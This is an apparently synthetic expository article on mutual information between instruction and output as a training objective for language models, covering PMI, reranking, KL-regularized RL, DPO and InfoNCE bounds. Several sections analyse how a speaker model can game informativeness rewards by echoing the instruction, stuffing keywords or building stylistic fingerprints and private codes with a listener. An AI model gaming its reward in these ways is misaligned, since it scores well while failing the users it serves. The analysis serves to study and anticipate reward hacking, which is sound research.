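# Mutual information between instruction and output as a training objective

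## What it means to reward an output for being informative about its input

Mutual information (MI), a quantity from information theory, is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. Researchers in speech recognition, dialogue, simulated control and language-model training have all used it as an objective. They reward a system for outputs from which the input can be identified, such as a reply that could answer only one message, or an action whose effects show which action it was. This is appealing because nobody has to judge quality, since the score depends only on how inputs and outputs are statistically related. But an output can make its input perfectly identifiable and still be no use to the person who supplied it.

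Researchers first applied the objective to text generation to make replies less dull. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of consecutive film-subtitle lines to predict each line from the one before. They then looked at which replies it rated most likely, by average log-likelihood (the logarithm of a probability, so values nearer zero mean likelier replies). For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know", which scored −0.91, while "My name is Robert" scored −1.55. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

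This is roughly what one should expect from a model that has learned its data well. The words "I don't know" appear in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for such a varied collection, and they can follow almost any question. Informative answers split their probability among Robert, John and every other name. A system that always picks the likeliest reply will therefore tend to pick a generic one. Li and colleagues proposed changing how replies are scored, by removing the credit a reply gets merely for being common.

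### Entropy, mutual information and the score of a single pair

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an input X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Eight equally likely instructions have an entropy of 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the output Y. Mutual information is the difference:

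I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If every output narrows the eight instructions down to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the MI is 2 bits. If the system answers all eight with "I don't know", the MI is zero. The MI also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), so maximizing it favors outputs that vary widely across instructions but are predictable given the instruction. A system that picks its replies at random, regardless of the instruction, has a high H(Y) but an equally high H(Y|X), so its MI is also zero.

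MI is an average over many pairs, and to choose or reward one particular output a researcher needs a score for one pair. That score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x).

Here p(y) is the probability of the output averaged over all inputs. The two expressions are equal by Bayes' theorem, since both equal the logarithm of p(x,y) divided by p(x)p(y). Averaging PMI over the input-output pairs a system produces gives the MI, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses this average to measure how strongly a language model's responses depend on its prompts.

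An example with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does. Suppose a generic reply has probability 0.10 after a certain message and 0.08 across all messages. Its PMI is log₂(0.10/0.08), or 0.32 bits. A specific reply has probability 0.02 after the same message but only 0.0005 across all messages, so its PMI is log₂(0.02/0.0005), or 5.3 bits. The generic reply is five times as likely after the message, but the specific reply's PMI is about 5 bits higher.

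The expression log p(x|y) − log p(x) uses the same numbers to measure how much a reply helps someone guess the message it answers. Suppose people send this message once in a thousand times. Someone who sees the generic reply should raise the message's probability only from 0.001 to 0.00125, but someone who sees the specific reply should raise it to 0.04, forty times the starting value.

This way of writing the score is also more practical because it avoids p(y). Computing p(y) exactly would mean working out how likely the reply is after every message that anyone might send. The term log p(x) is the same for all candidate replies to a given message, so it drops out when one compares them. That leaves log p(x|y), the log-probability that a guesser who sees only the output assigns to the true input. This guesser, which can be a model or a person, is called the listener, and the model that produces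 the output is called the speaker. Li and colleagues made their listener by training a network of the same design as the speaker, with messages and replies swapped. Such a listener only estimates p(x|y), so a speaker's score depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

Often only one part of the input matters. Conditional mutual information is what the output reveals about that part, C, for someone who already has the rest of the input, X:

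I(C;Y|X) = H(C|X) − H(C|X,Y),

with the score log p(y|x,c) − log p(y|x) for a single case. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, give the example of two people who both ask a language model to "Explain random variables". One has a PhD in mathematics and the other is in seventh grade. A textbook paragraph on random variables reveals plenty about the question, so its ordinary PMI with the prompt is high, but it would suit either reader about equally well, and its conditional PMI with the reader's background is near zero.

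The gap also appears in practice. In one test case, a person turns down other lunch plans to join a colleague at a coffee shop, mentioning a craving for salad. The user asks for an explanation of the person's motive that considers the social dynamics between colleagues. When models simply received this request in the prompt, their explanations focused on the salad craving.

### One quantity in several fields

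The objective is older than neural dialogue. Bahl, Brown, de Souza and Mercer proposed it in 1986 for speech recognition, as an alternative to maximum-likelihood training. Woodland and Povey explain in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* that maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the correct words without regard to competing word strings. Normandin (1991) reports in *Hidden Markov Models, Maximum Mutual Information Estimation, and the Speech Recognition Problem* that the IBM speech group cut its isolated-word errors by 18% with the new method.

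In the speech case, unlike the others, the system being trained is the listener, which recovers the word sequence X from the recorded sound Y. Normandin shows that if the language model that supplies the probabilities of word sequences stays fixed, H(X) is constant, so raising the mutual information just means raising the probability of the right words given the sound. Training the recogniser can't change how distinctly people speak, but when the reward goes to a speaker, the speaker's outputs can change to make the input easier to recover.

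| Field | Input | Output | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Message | Reply | The reply points back to this message and few others |
| Reference | The object meant (the referent) | Description | A hearer can pick the object out from among others |
| Control | Action | Later state of the surroundings | The state shows which action the agent took |
| Prediction | Past observations | Future observations | The past narrows down a future that could have gone many ways |
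| Skills | A code that selects a behaviour | The resulting course of action | An observer can tell which code was in force |
| Following principles | Principle, with the query given | Response | A reader can tell which principle the model had |

The skills row comes from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models to get them to try several different lines of reasoning on one problem. The principles row describes *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024), in which Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues trained language models to raise the conditional MI between written principles and responses, given the user's query. They assumed that a model that has only been pretrained already has a weak statistical link between a principle and the behaviour that would fulfil it, and that training could strengthen this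 link.

The objective is easier to abuse in the dialogue row than in the control row. A language model can write any words, while an agent in the control row has to convey its information through the physics of its surroundings, which may not allow it.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program either draws one at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. The probability of a whole output y given an input x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log p(y|x) is quick to compute for any text, including text the model did not write.

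The least invasive use of an informativeness score is reranking. The speaker stays as it is and proposes a list of candidates, and a program picks the one with the best score. Li and colleagues scored candidates by a mixture,

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y),

where λ sets how much the listener counts. By Bayes' theorem this ranks replies to a given message in the same order as log p(y|x) − λ log p(y). In the example above the specific reply overtakes the generic one once λ passes about 0.32, so it does not take the full objective to dislodge "I don't know". Reranking is fairly safe, because the candidates all come from an ordinary model and are usually grammatical. For the same reason it is limited: a good reply that never made the list cannot win.

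Reinforcement learning changes the speaker itself. In the policy-gradient version, the speaker samples an output, a program gives it a reward r(x,y), and an update to the speaker's parameters makes outputs with above-average reward more probable and the others less so. The reward can come from any source that yields a number, such as a listener model's log p(x|y) or a record of whether a person guessed right. After enough updates, outputs that the original model would almost never have produced can become common. Some will be better than anything on a reranker's list, and some will be rubbish that the listener happens to score highly. Fränken and colleagues warn that a model optimized too far on their objective produces "gibberish".

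The usual restraint is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write p for the reference model (the model as it was before this training) and π for the speaker in training. Training then maximises

average of r(x,y) − β × average of (log π(y|x) − log p(y|x)),

with both averages taken over the speaker's own outputs. An output that the speaker now favours and the reference model found very unlikely is expensive, and β sets the price. The best possible speaker under this trade-off has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β).

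If the reward is PMI under the reference model and β = 1, the generic reply's weight becomes 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 and the specific reply's becomes 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so the specific reply goes from five times less likely than the generic one to more than six times more likely. With β = 10, the generic reply stays about three and a half times more likely. The same reward can thus change the speaker's behavior only slightly or reverse its preference, depending on the β the researcher chooses.

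Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same trade-off without a separate reward or any sampling during training. It learns from pairs, each with a chosen output a and a rejected output b for the same input. Turning the formula for the best speaker around gives the reward as β log(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on x, and that term cancels when one compares two outputs for one input. DPO therefore minimises

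−log σ( β log(π(a|x)/p(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/p(b|x)) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, relative to the reference model, the chosen output should gain on the rejected one. People usually supply the choices, but they need not. Nam and colleagues take as the chosen output a reply that the model wrote for the right prompt, and as the rejected one a reply that it wrote for some other prompt. The contrast then carries information about which prompt a reply belongs to, and nobody has labelled anything.

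### Informative outputs that do not help

None of these formulas measures whether the output follows the instruction. Information theory has left this out from the start. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon defined the problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That is the right approach for a telephone company, but it omits something that matters for a system that should carry out instructions. Data on people's preferences suggest that the omission matters in more than rare cases. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used two open language models of about 7 billion parameters to measure the MI between query and response for preferred and dispreferred answers. The preferred answer had the higher MI for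 some queries, and the dispreferred answer had it for the rest.

The gap leads to three failures, all of which score well because a listener can recover the input from the output. Suppose the instruction is "How long should I boil an egg?"

Restating is repeating the input in the output: "You would like to know how long to boil an egg."

Keyword stuffing fills the output with words that identify the input but sacrifices grammar or sense, as in "Egg boil minutes egg pan water boil."

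Stylistic fingerprinting is marking the output with a format or turn of phrase that identifies the input but does nothing to carry it out. For example, a speaker might open every answer about cooking with "Right then" and every answer about travel with "Well now". This is the hardest one to spot, because the rest of the answer may be good and because users sometimes want a particular style. One of the principles that Fränken and colleagues used for summaries was to talk like a pirate. A summary full of "arr" follows that principle, but if the instruction was to be concise, the "arr" would be a fingerprint, and a listener that had learned to associate "arr" with that instruction would reward it just as well.

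## Mathematical analysis of which outputs score highest

Suppose a system receives one of four questions with equal probability: "What is the capital of France?", "How many legs does a spider have?", "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "What color is a ripe banana?" The entropy of the questions is 2 bits. Since H(X|Y) cannot be negative, the highest possible MI between question and answer is also 2 bits.

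| How the system answers | MI (bits) |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" every time | 0 |
| "Paris", "Eight", "Au" and "Yellow" | 2 |
| The question, repeated word for word | 2 |
| "Good question", ending in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or three dots, depending on the question | 2 |

In every row the question determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero and the MI equals H(Y). H(Y) is 0 if the same output appears every time and 2 bits if four outputs appear equally often, regardless of their content. The outputs in the last row identify the question without answering it, and they score the same as the correct answers.

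Even this tie depends on each question having its own answer. Replace the banana question with "How many legs does a scorpion have?" Spiders and scorpions both have eight legs, so a correct system now says "Paris" a quarter of the time, "Au" a quarter of the time and "Eight" half the time:

I(X;Y) = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits.

The other half bit is missing because someone who sees "Eight" cannot tell which animal the question was about. If the system writes "Eight" for spiders and "Eight!" for scorpions, the MI rises to 2 bits. Answering "Six" for scorpions also gives 2 bits, although the answer is false. So does "A scorpion has eight legs". Many people would prefer that to the bare number, so repeating part of the question is not always a fault.

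The gap can be much wider with more questions. A million equally likely yes-or-no questions have an entropy of about 20 bits. If half the true answers are yes, a system that answers every question correctly in one word has an MI of 1 bit, while a system that only repeats the questions has an MI of about 20 bits.

### Why obeying and disobeying can score the same

Two symmetries cause these ties. Let f be any one-to-one rule for rewriting outputs, such as a cipher. The rewritten output f(y) appears exactly when y would have appeared, so p(x,f(y)) = p(x,y) and p(f(y)) = p(y). MI is the average of log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], and every term in this average keeps its value and weight, so the MI stays the same. In the first example, replacing each correct answer with a copy of its question is such a rewriting.

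*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network's output can have the maximum MI and still be less useful to a simple classifier than the raw input. The researchers worked with images of handwritten digits and used neural networks whose input can always be reconstructed exactly from their output. Every such network preserves all the information in its input, so it has the maximum MI. The researchers deliberately trained one to make its output hard for a simple classifier to use. Given the raw pixels of the top half of an image, the classifier identified the digit correctly about 85% of the time, but it did worse when given the network's output. The paper compares this output to a compressed image file, which contains the whole picture in a form that a simple classifier would probably struggle to read.

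Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the same invariance means that MI does not depend on how far a simulated agent travels, so agents often learn skills in which they barely move.

The other symmetry leaves the outputs alone and deals them out to different instructions. Let σ be a permutation of the instructions, and let a new speaker answer x as the old one would have answered σ(x). If all instructions are equally likely, each output is as common overall as before, so H(Y) does not change. H(Y|X) is an average of the same numbers in a different order, so it does not change either, and nor does the MI. (If some instructions are more common than others, this proof covers only permutations that swap equally common ones. But a speaker with a separate output for every instruction has an MI of H(X) however one shuffles them.)

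If the instructions "Be brief" and "Be thorough" are equally likely, a speaker that always obeys them has an MI of 1 bit. So does a speaker that always writes a long reply to "Be brief" and a short reply to "Be thorough". This matters for Fränken and colleagues' training because they had a language model write principles together with their antitheses.

The same obstacle arises in research on cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) studies agents that must cooperate with a partner they have never met. If relabeling the available actions leaves the payoffs unchanged, the agents have no good way to choose among the labelings, so two agents that trained separately may choose differently. The paper proposes training each agent with partners that act under random relabelings, so that it does not rely on an arbitrary convention. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for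 Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that removing arbitrary conventions is not enough to determine what the agents should coordinate on. It therefore gives them what both are attending to as an outside signal.

A speaker also needs something besides MI to determine which replies go with which instructions. A listener that already understands ordinary English can provide this, because it will not infer "Be brief" from a long reply. The speaker's behavior before training can also provide it. For example, if a model writes a short reply 60% of the time when the instruction is "Be brief" and 40% of the time when it is "Be thorough", half the replies are short when averaged over the two instructions. A short reply then has a PMI with "Be brief" of log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits, and a long one has −0.32 bits. Training on this score with β = 1 raises the share of short replies under "Be brief" from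 60% to 69%. Repeating the process with the trained model as the new reference each time raises the share to 84% and then 96%.

A model that starts at 40% falls instead, to 31%, 16% and then 4%. At exactly 50%, training changes nothing because every PMI is zero. So the weak link that Fränken and colleagues assume between principles and behavior must exist before training, and it must be in the right direction.

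### Variety across instructions and within one

A model can maximize the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) by giving each instruction X one fixed reply Y that differs from all the others. Replies to the same instruction can also vary without lowering the mutual information.

A speaker receives one of two equally likely requests, "Name a fruit" or "Name something red". It answers the first with "cherry" or "banana" and the second with "cherry" or "brick", choosing between the two words with equal probability. Half its outputs are "cherry", so H(Y) is 1.5 bits. H(Y|X) is 1 bit, and the MI is half a bit. If the speaker always says "banana" to the first request and "brick" to the second, the MI doubles to 1 bit. The MI is also 1 bit if the speaker chooses at random between "banana" and "lemon" for the first and between "brick" and "ruby" for the second, since H(Y) is then 2 bits and H(Y|X)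 is 1.

Random variation does not lower the MI as long as the outputs for different instructions do not overlap. The objective penalizes "cherry" because it is a good answer to both requests. Maximizing MI requires one fixed reply to each request only when the speaker has few outputs to choose from. With two possible outputs and two requests, any randomness lowers the MI.

Nam and colleagues measured variety in their trained language models' replies with self-BLEU, which is higher when texts share more word sequences. Contrastive training lowered average self-BLEU in all five models they tested. The largest drop was from 0.310 to 0.256, and the smallest from 0.310 to 0.309. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it slightly in every model. They explain that after contrastive training, the models' replies to the same prompt differed more between users, which fits the first term of the identity.

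### The best speaker for a fixed listener

Now take a listener that does not change during training, and let L(x|y) be the probability it gives to instruction x after seeing output y. With log L(x|y) as the reward, the earlier formula for the best speaker under a KL penalty can be proved in a few steps. For each instruction x, with p as the reference model, training maximizes

Σ π(y|x) [log L(x|y) − β log(π(y|x)/p(y|x))],

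where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Moving log L(x|y) inside the other logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (p(y|x) L(x|y)^(1/β)) ].

The product p(y|x) L(x|y)^(1/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and let π*(y|x) be the product divided by Z. The whole expression then equals −β times the KL divergence of π from π*, plus β log Z. The speaker cannot affect Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best speaker is

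π*(y|x) = p(y|x) L(x|y)^(1/β) / Z.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof for rewards in general. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best speaker puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, even if many others are nearly as good.

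One can also think of the exponent 1/β as a number of guessers. With β = 1, the formula describes drawing a reply from the reference model, having one guesser pick an instruction at random according to L(x|y), and keeping the reply only if the guess is right. With 1/β = 4, four guessers pick independently, and all four must be right. If each guesser has a one-in-four chance of picking the right instruction from a good answer, that answer passes once in 256 tries on average, while a reply that copies the instruction nearly always passes.

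In this example with invented numbers, the reference model responds to an instruction with a good answer with probability 0.2, a generic one with probability 0.5 and an echo of the question with probability 0.001. The listener assigns the true instruction a probability of 0.25 after the good answer, 0.01 after the generic one and 0.99 after the echo. With β = 1, the three weights are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.00099. The table shows each reply's share among these three for several strengths of the objective.

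| 1/β | Good answer | Generic answer | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 28.5% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 76.3% | under 0.1% | 23.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | under 0.1% | 83.0% |

The good answer does best near 1/β = 1.5, where it has about 94%. From there on, more pressure makes the speaker worse. The echo catches up when its advantage with the listener makes up for its rarity:

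1/β = log(0.2/0.001) / log(0.99/0.25) ≈ 3.85,

which is a β of about 0.26. This is a case of a general condition that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive for any two outputs. They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of just 0.1 between two outputs that the reference model finds equally likely makes the better-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as probable. The echo's lead over the good answer in the example is about 1.4 (in natural logarithms), so at such a setting the best speaker would do nothing but echo.

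GX-Chen and colleagues also show that two outputs with equal rewards have the same probability ratio at the optimum as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. This limits what a model can learn from an informativeness reward. If a true and a false answer identify the question equally well, and the false one is more probable under the reference model, it remains more probable at the optimum by the same ratio.

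The formula also explains keyword stuffing. Changing a text raises its probability under π* if the gain in log L is larger than β times the loss in log p. Suppose inserting the word "egg" doubles the listener's probability for the right question, but makes the sentence ten times less likely under the reference model because it breaks the grammar. The insertion then raises the text's probability under π* if β is below log 2/log 10, or about 0.30. The listener's probability cannot exceed 1, so once it is near 0.99, more keywords add almost nothing. How many keywords are worth adding therefore depends on the contrast set, which is the set of alternatives the listener has to rule out. One word may be enough to separate a question about eggs from questions about tax, but not from a hundred other questions about eggs.

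### Reranking and rare outputs

Reranking can select the echo only if the reference model produces it, which in the example happens once in a thousand samples. The chance that at least one of N candidates is an echo is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 2% for 20 candidates and 63% for 1,000. If an echo appears, reranking selects it because it has the highest listener score.

Suppose the remaining 30% or so of replies all score below the good answer. The good answer then wins whenever it is on the list and the echo is not, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.799^N. This probability is 20% for one candidate and 67% for five, peaks at about 97% for 24, and falls to 37% by 1,000. Quality rises and then falls, as it does with the KL penalty. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common conditions that this kind of selection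 meets, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the pressure increases. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

Even so, when reranking fails, the damage is usually limited. Choosing among N candidates can make any output at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, while reinforcement learning with a small β has no such cap. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes reranking as already effectively KL-regularized, unless N grows exponentially.

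Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often a judge prefers the selected output to an ordinary one. They prove that if the scorer usually agrees with the judge about pairs of typical outputs, choosing the best-scoring of N candidates is as good as any method, provided N is well chosen. If N is too large, the procedure selects rare outputs that the scorer overrates. They show that penalizing candidates to which the reference model assigns low probability prevents this.

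The echo is such an output. Only about one in 500 pairs drawn from the reference model would contain an echo, so a researcher could test the listener on ordinary pairs, find it almost flawless, and still get echoes from a long list or a small β.

### When the listener adapts to the speaker

In many experiments the listener learns too. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, analyze games in which a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to work out what the object was. For any given speaker, the best listener follows Bayes' theorem:

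L*(x|y) = p(x) π(y|x) / Σ p(x′) π(y|x′),

where the sum runs over all possible objects x′. An actual listener L may fall short of this. Rita and colleagues show that the average loss, −log L(x|y), splits into two parts:

average loss = H(X|Y) + average KL divergence of L* from L.

The first part measures ambiguity in the messages themselves, and the second measures the listener's error in interpreting them. In the earlier example of four questions with separate answers, suppose the listener assigns 97% probability to the question an answer really belongs to and 1% to each of the others. If the speaker shuffles the answers, so that it outputs "Yellow" when the question is about France, the messages are still unambiguous and H(X|Y) is still zero. But the listener now assigns the true question a probability of only 0.01, so the second part of the loss rises from 0.04 bits to 6.6.

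If the listener is retrained on the shuffled answers, the 6.6 bits disappear. If it is always retrained to match the speaker's current outputs, only H(X|Y) remains, and minimizing that is the same as maximizing MI. Both symmetries then return in full, because retraining removes the listener's grounding in ordinary English, which had led the speaker to favor some outputs over others.

Adaptation also changes how much pressure it takes for the speaker to develop a code. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, study a standard model of how people choose their words, which has the same form as the formula for π*. If no utterance costs more than another, speaker and listener in this model together maximize

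H(Y|X) + α × average of log L(x|y).

Apart from a constant factor and a constant term, this is the earlier objective with a reference model that finds all utterances equally likely, and α stands for 1/β. If the listener keeps up, the average of log L is I(X;Y) − H(X). Substituting that, and H(Y) − I(X;Y) for H(Y|X), gives

H(Y) + (α − 1) I(X;Y) − α H(X).

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is a critical point when there are as many utterances as meanings, all are equally likely, and no utterance is ruled out for any meaning. The best speaker chooses utterances at random when α < 1 and uses a different utterance for each meaning when α > 1.

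Fingerprints have the same threshold. In the spiders and scorpions example, suppose the reference model ends its answer with a full stop half the time and an exclamation mark the other half. A speaker that uses the full stop only for spiders and the exclamation mark only for scorpions gives an adapting listener 1 extra bit on these questions. The KL penalty is β times 1 bit, because the reference model would have chosen each ending half the time. If the speaker favours these pairings but doesn't always follow them, the gain and the penalty shrink by the same factor. The code therefore raises the score whenever β is below 1, whereas the echo needed a β below 0.26.

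Fingerprints can emerge under much weaker pressure than copying, because a speaker can build them from choices that are about equally likely under the reference model. A long reply contains many of these choices, including synonyms, punctuation, and whether to use a list or a paragraph. Twenty independent two-way choices are enough to single out one instruction in a million. A fixed listener that ignores punctuation gives no reward for a code built from it.

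Nam and colleagues use a similar argument to justify computing PMI under the frozen reference model. They reason that if the score came from the model in training, the model could raise it by manipulating its own output distribution without changing what its replies do. Using the frozen model prevents this, but a reply that echoes the instruction can still score high.

### Predictions for experiments

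When a speaker trains against a fixed listener, we would expect its replies to become more specific and useful at first as optimization pressure increases, and only later to turn into copies of the instruction and strings of keywords. The listener's score would rise throughout, so an experiment needs a separate measure of quality to detect the change. With reranking, the change should come late and depend on the number of candidates.

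Replacing the listener with a new model or a person should show whether the speaker is copying the instruction or using a private code. Anyone can recover an instruction from a copy of it, so accuracy should change little if the speaker is copying. If the speaker and the original listener have developed a code together, accuracy should fall sharply. It should fall most on instructions that share a right answer, because the answer alone can't show which instruction was given.

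The permutation argument could be tested on models that start out slightly disobedient, for example by writing longer replies when the instruction asks for brevity. If the listener adapts and nothing else in training favors obedience, training should make these models more consistently disobedient, and their MI should rise just as it does for models that start out obedient.

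## Mathematical analysis of what the training estimates measure

The examples so far had a few instructions with known probabilities, so we could calculate the MI exactly. We can't do this for real text, because p(y) is an average over every prompt that people might send. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and no formula gives the frequency of each.

Averaging over a sample of prompts can still leave a wide range of possible MI values. Suppose a reply has probability 0.01 after its own prompt and 10⁻¹² after each of 15 others. The PMI is about 33 bits if the average leaves out the reply's own prompt, but 4 bits if the average includes it. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that, on average, the estimate is at least the true MI when the prompt is left out and at most the true MI when it is included. So if typical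 replies look like this one, we learn only that the MI is between 4 and 33 bits.

Researchers therefore usually train on a lower bound, which is a quantity that they can compute and that never exceeds the MI.

### A lower bound from any listener

Barber and Agakov proposed the simplest such bound in 2003. It follows from the earlier result that a listener's average loss is H(X|Y) plus a KL divergence. Since the MI is H(X) − H(X|Y), a listener with probabilities q(x|y) gives

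I(X;Y) = H(X) + average of log q(x|y) + average of log[p(x|y)/q(x|y)].

The last term is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so dropping it leaves

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + average of log q(x|y).

The speaker cannot affect H(X), so a researcher can train on this bound without knowing H(X), but needs H(X) to report the result in bits. Rewarding a speaker with a listener's log-probability therefore raises a lower bound on the MI, however poor the listener is.

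With a poor listener, the bound leaves out some of the mutual information. Suppose there are eight equally likely instructions, each combining one of four topics with "briefly" or "in detail", and the speaker always obeys. The mutual information is 3 bits. A listener that recognizes the topic but ignores length gives the right instruction a probability of ½, so the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The missing bit is about length, so the speaker gets the same reward whether or not it obeys that part of the instruction.

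### InfoNCE as a multiple-choice question

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, spares the listener from having to assign a probability to every possible instruction. The listener sees one output y and a list of N instructions. One of them produced the output, and the other N − 1 are independent random draws from the same distribution. The listener gives each instruction a score f(x,y) and turns the scores into probabilities:

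q(i) = exp f(xᵢ,y) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ,y).

The InfoNCE estimate is log N plus the average of log q for the right answer.

To see why this is a lower bound on the MI, let S be the list and Z the position of the right answer.

1. Apply the Barber-Agakov bound to Z instead of X. All N positions are equally likely, so H(Z) = log N, and I(Z;S,Y) ≥ log N + average of log q(Z).
2. The list alone gives no clue to Z, because every instruction on it comes from the same distribution. So I(Z;S,Y) = I(Z;Y|S).
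3. By the chain rule for information, I(S,Z;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(Z;Y|S), so I(Z;Y|S) is at most I(S,Z;Y).
4. The list and the position affect the output only through the instruction at that position, so I(S,Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Together these give I(X;Y) ≥ log N + the average of log q(Z). Poole and colleagues published the first proof of this bound, using a different argument. The original derivation had relied on an approximation.

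The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the estimate cannot exceed log N, however informative the outputs are. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves a stricter limit. When the MI is I bits, the estimate is at most I − log₂(1 + (2^I − 1)/N), so it falls short of the MI even when log N is at least I.

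| Size of contrast set (N) | Ceiling, log N | Stricter limit if the MI is 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit (0.69 nats) | 0.91 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits (2.77 nats) | 3.05 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits (6.93 nats) | 3.98 bits |

For training, the ceiling can even be useful, because a small contrast set limits how much the speaker can earn from extra keywords.

### How the alternatives change what counts

InfoNCE rewards a reply only for features that distinguish the right instruction from the others on the list. Suppose the instruction is "Explain vaccines to a child" and the 15 alternatives are about tax, football and other subjects. The listener can choose correctly from the word "vaccine" alone, so a reply written in the language of a medical journal can score the full 4 bits.

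Now suppose the instruction is "Explain vaccines to a child" and the only alternative is "Explain vaccines to a doctor". If the output only reveals that the topic is vaccines, the listener has even odds of identifying the instruction, and the estimate is log 2 + log ½ = 0. To score above zero, the speaker has to write differently for children and doctors. It could use simple words for children, but it could also open every reply for a child with "Right then". A hard contrast like this removes the reward for naming the topic, but the estimate still does not distinguish following the instruction from adding an arbitrary marker.

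Random contrast sets get harder as they grow. Suppose one instruction in a thousand is about vaccines. When the correct instruction is about vaccines, a random set of 16 contains another vaccine instruction about 1.5% of the time, and a set of 1,024 does about 64% of the time. If the speaker already names the topic, distinguishing between vaccine instructions can raise the estimate by at most about 0.015 bits on average with a set of 16, and 0.84 bits with a set of 1,024.

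Researchers can also choose hard alternatives deliberately. Fränken and colleagues contrast principles with their antitheses, while Nam and colleagues use replies to other prompts, which can be easy or hard contrasts. If the query is fixed and the principles are drawn independently, the proof above still holds conditional on the query, and InfoNCE is a lower bound on the conditional MI.

When the alternatives are hand-picked, InfoNCE is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the MI. Tschannen and colleagues prove that when the examples in a set depend on each other, it is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound, and in their simulation it came out too high. For example, if 99% of users want brevity and 1% want detail, the MI between this preference and the output is at most 0.08 bits. But if every contrast set contains one instruction of each kind and the speaker obeys, the estimate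 is 1 bit. The estimate may still be a good training signal, but it no longer measures how much outputs reveal about what users ask for.

### How much information a sample can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can avoid the ceiling with a guarantee. Their result covers any method that takes N sample pairs and returns a lower bound on the MI that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the pairs come from. When N is at least 50, such a method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

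The proof relies on very rare items hardly ever appearing twice in a sample. It starts with a distribution that has an extremely large number of rare items and replaces them with a pool whose size is a fixed multiple of N². Repeats are still unlikely, so a sample of N items looks the same as before. But the new distribution's entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and MI cannot exceed entropy. A method that is correct for the new distribution must therefore give a small estimate, and it must do the same for the original because the samples look alike.

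This is a serious limit for text. McAllester and Stratos estimate that two related news articles share about 120 bits of information, and that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55. By their formula, a million pairs cannot guarantee a lower bound above 47 bits, and guaranteeing 120 bits would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

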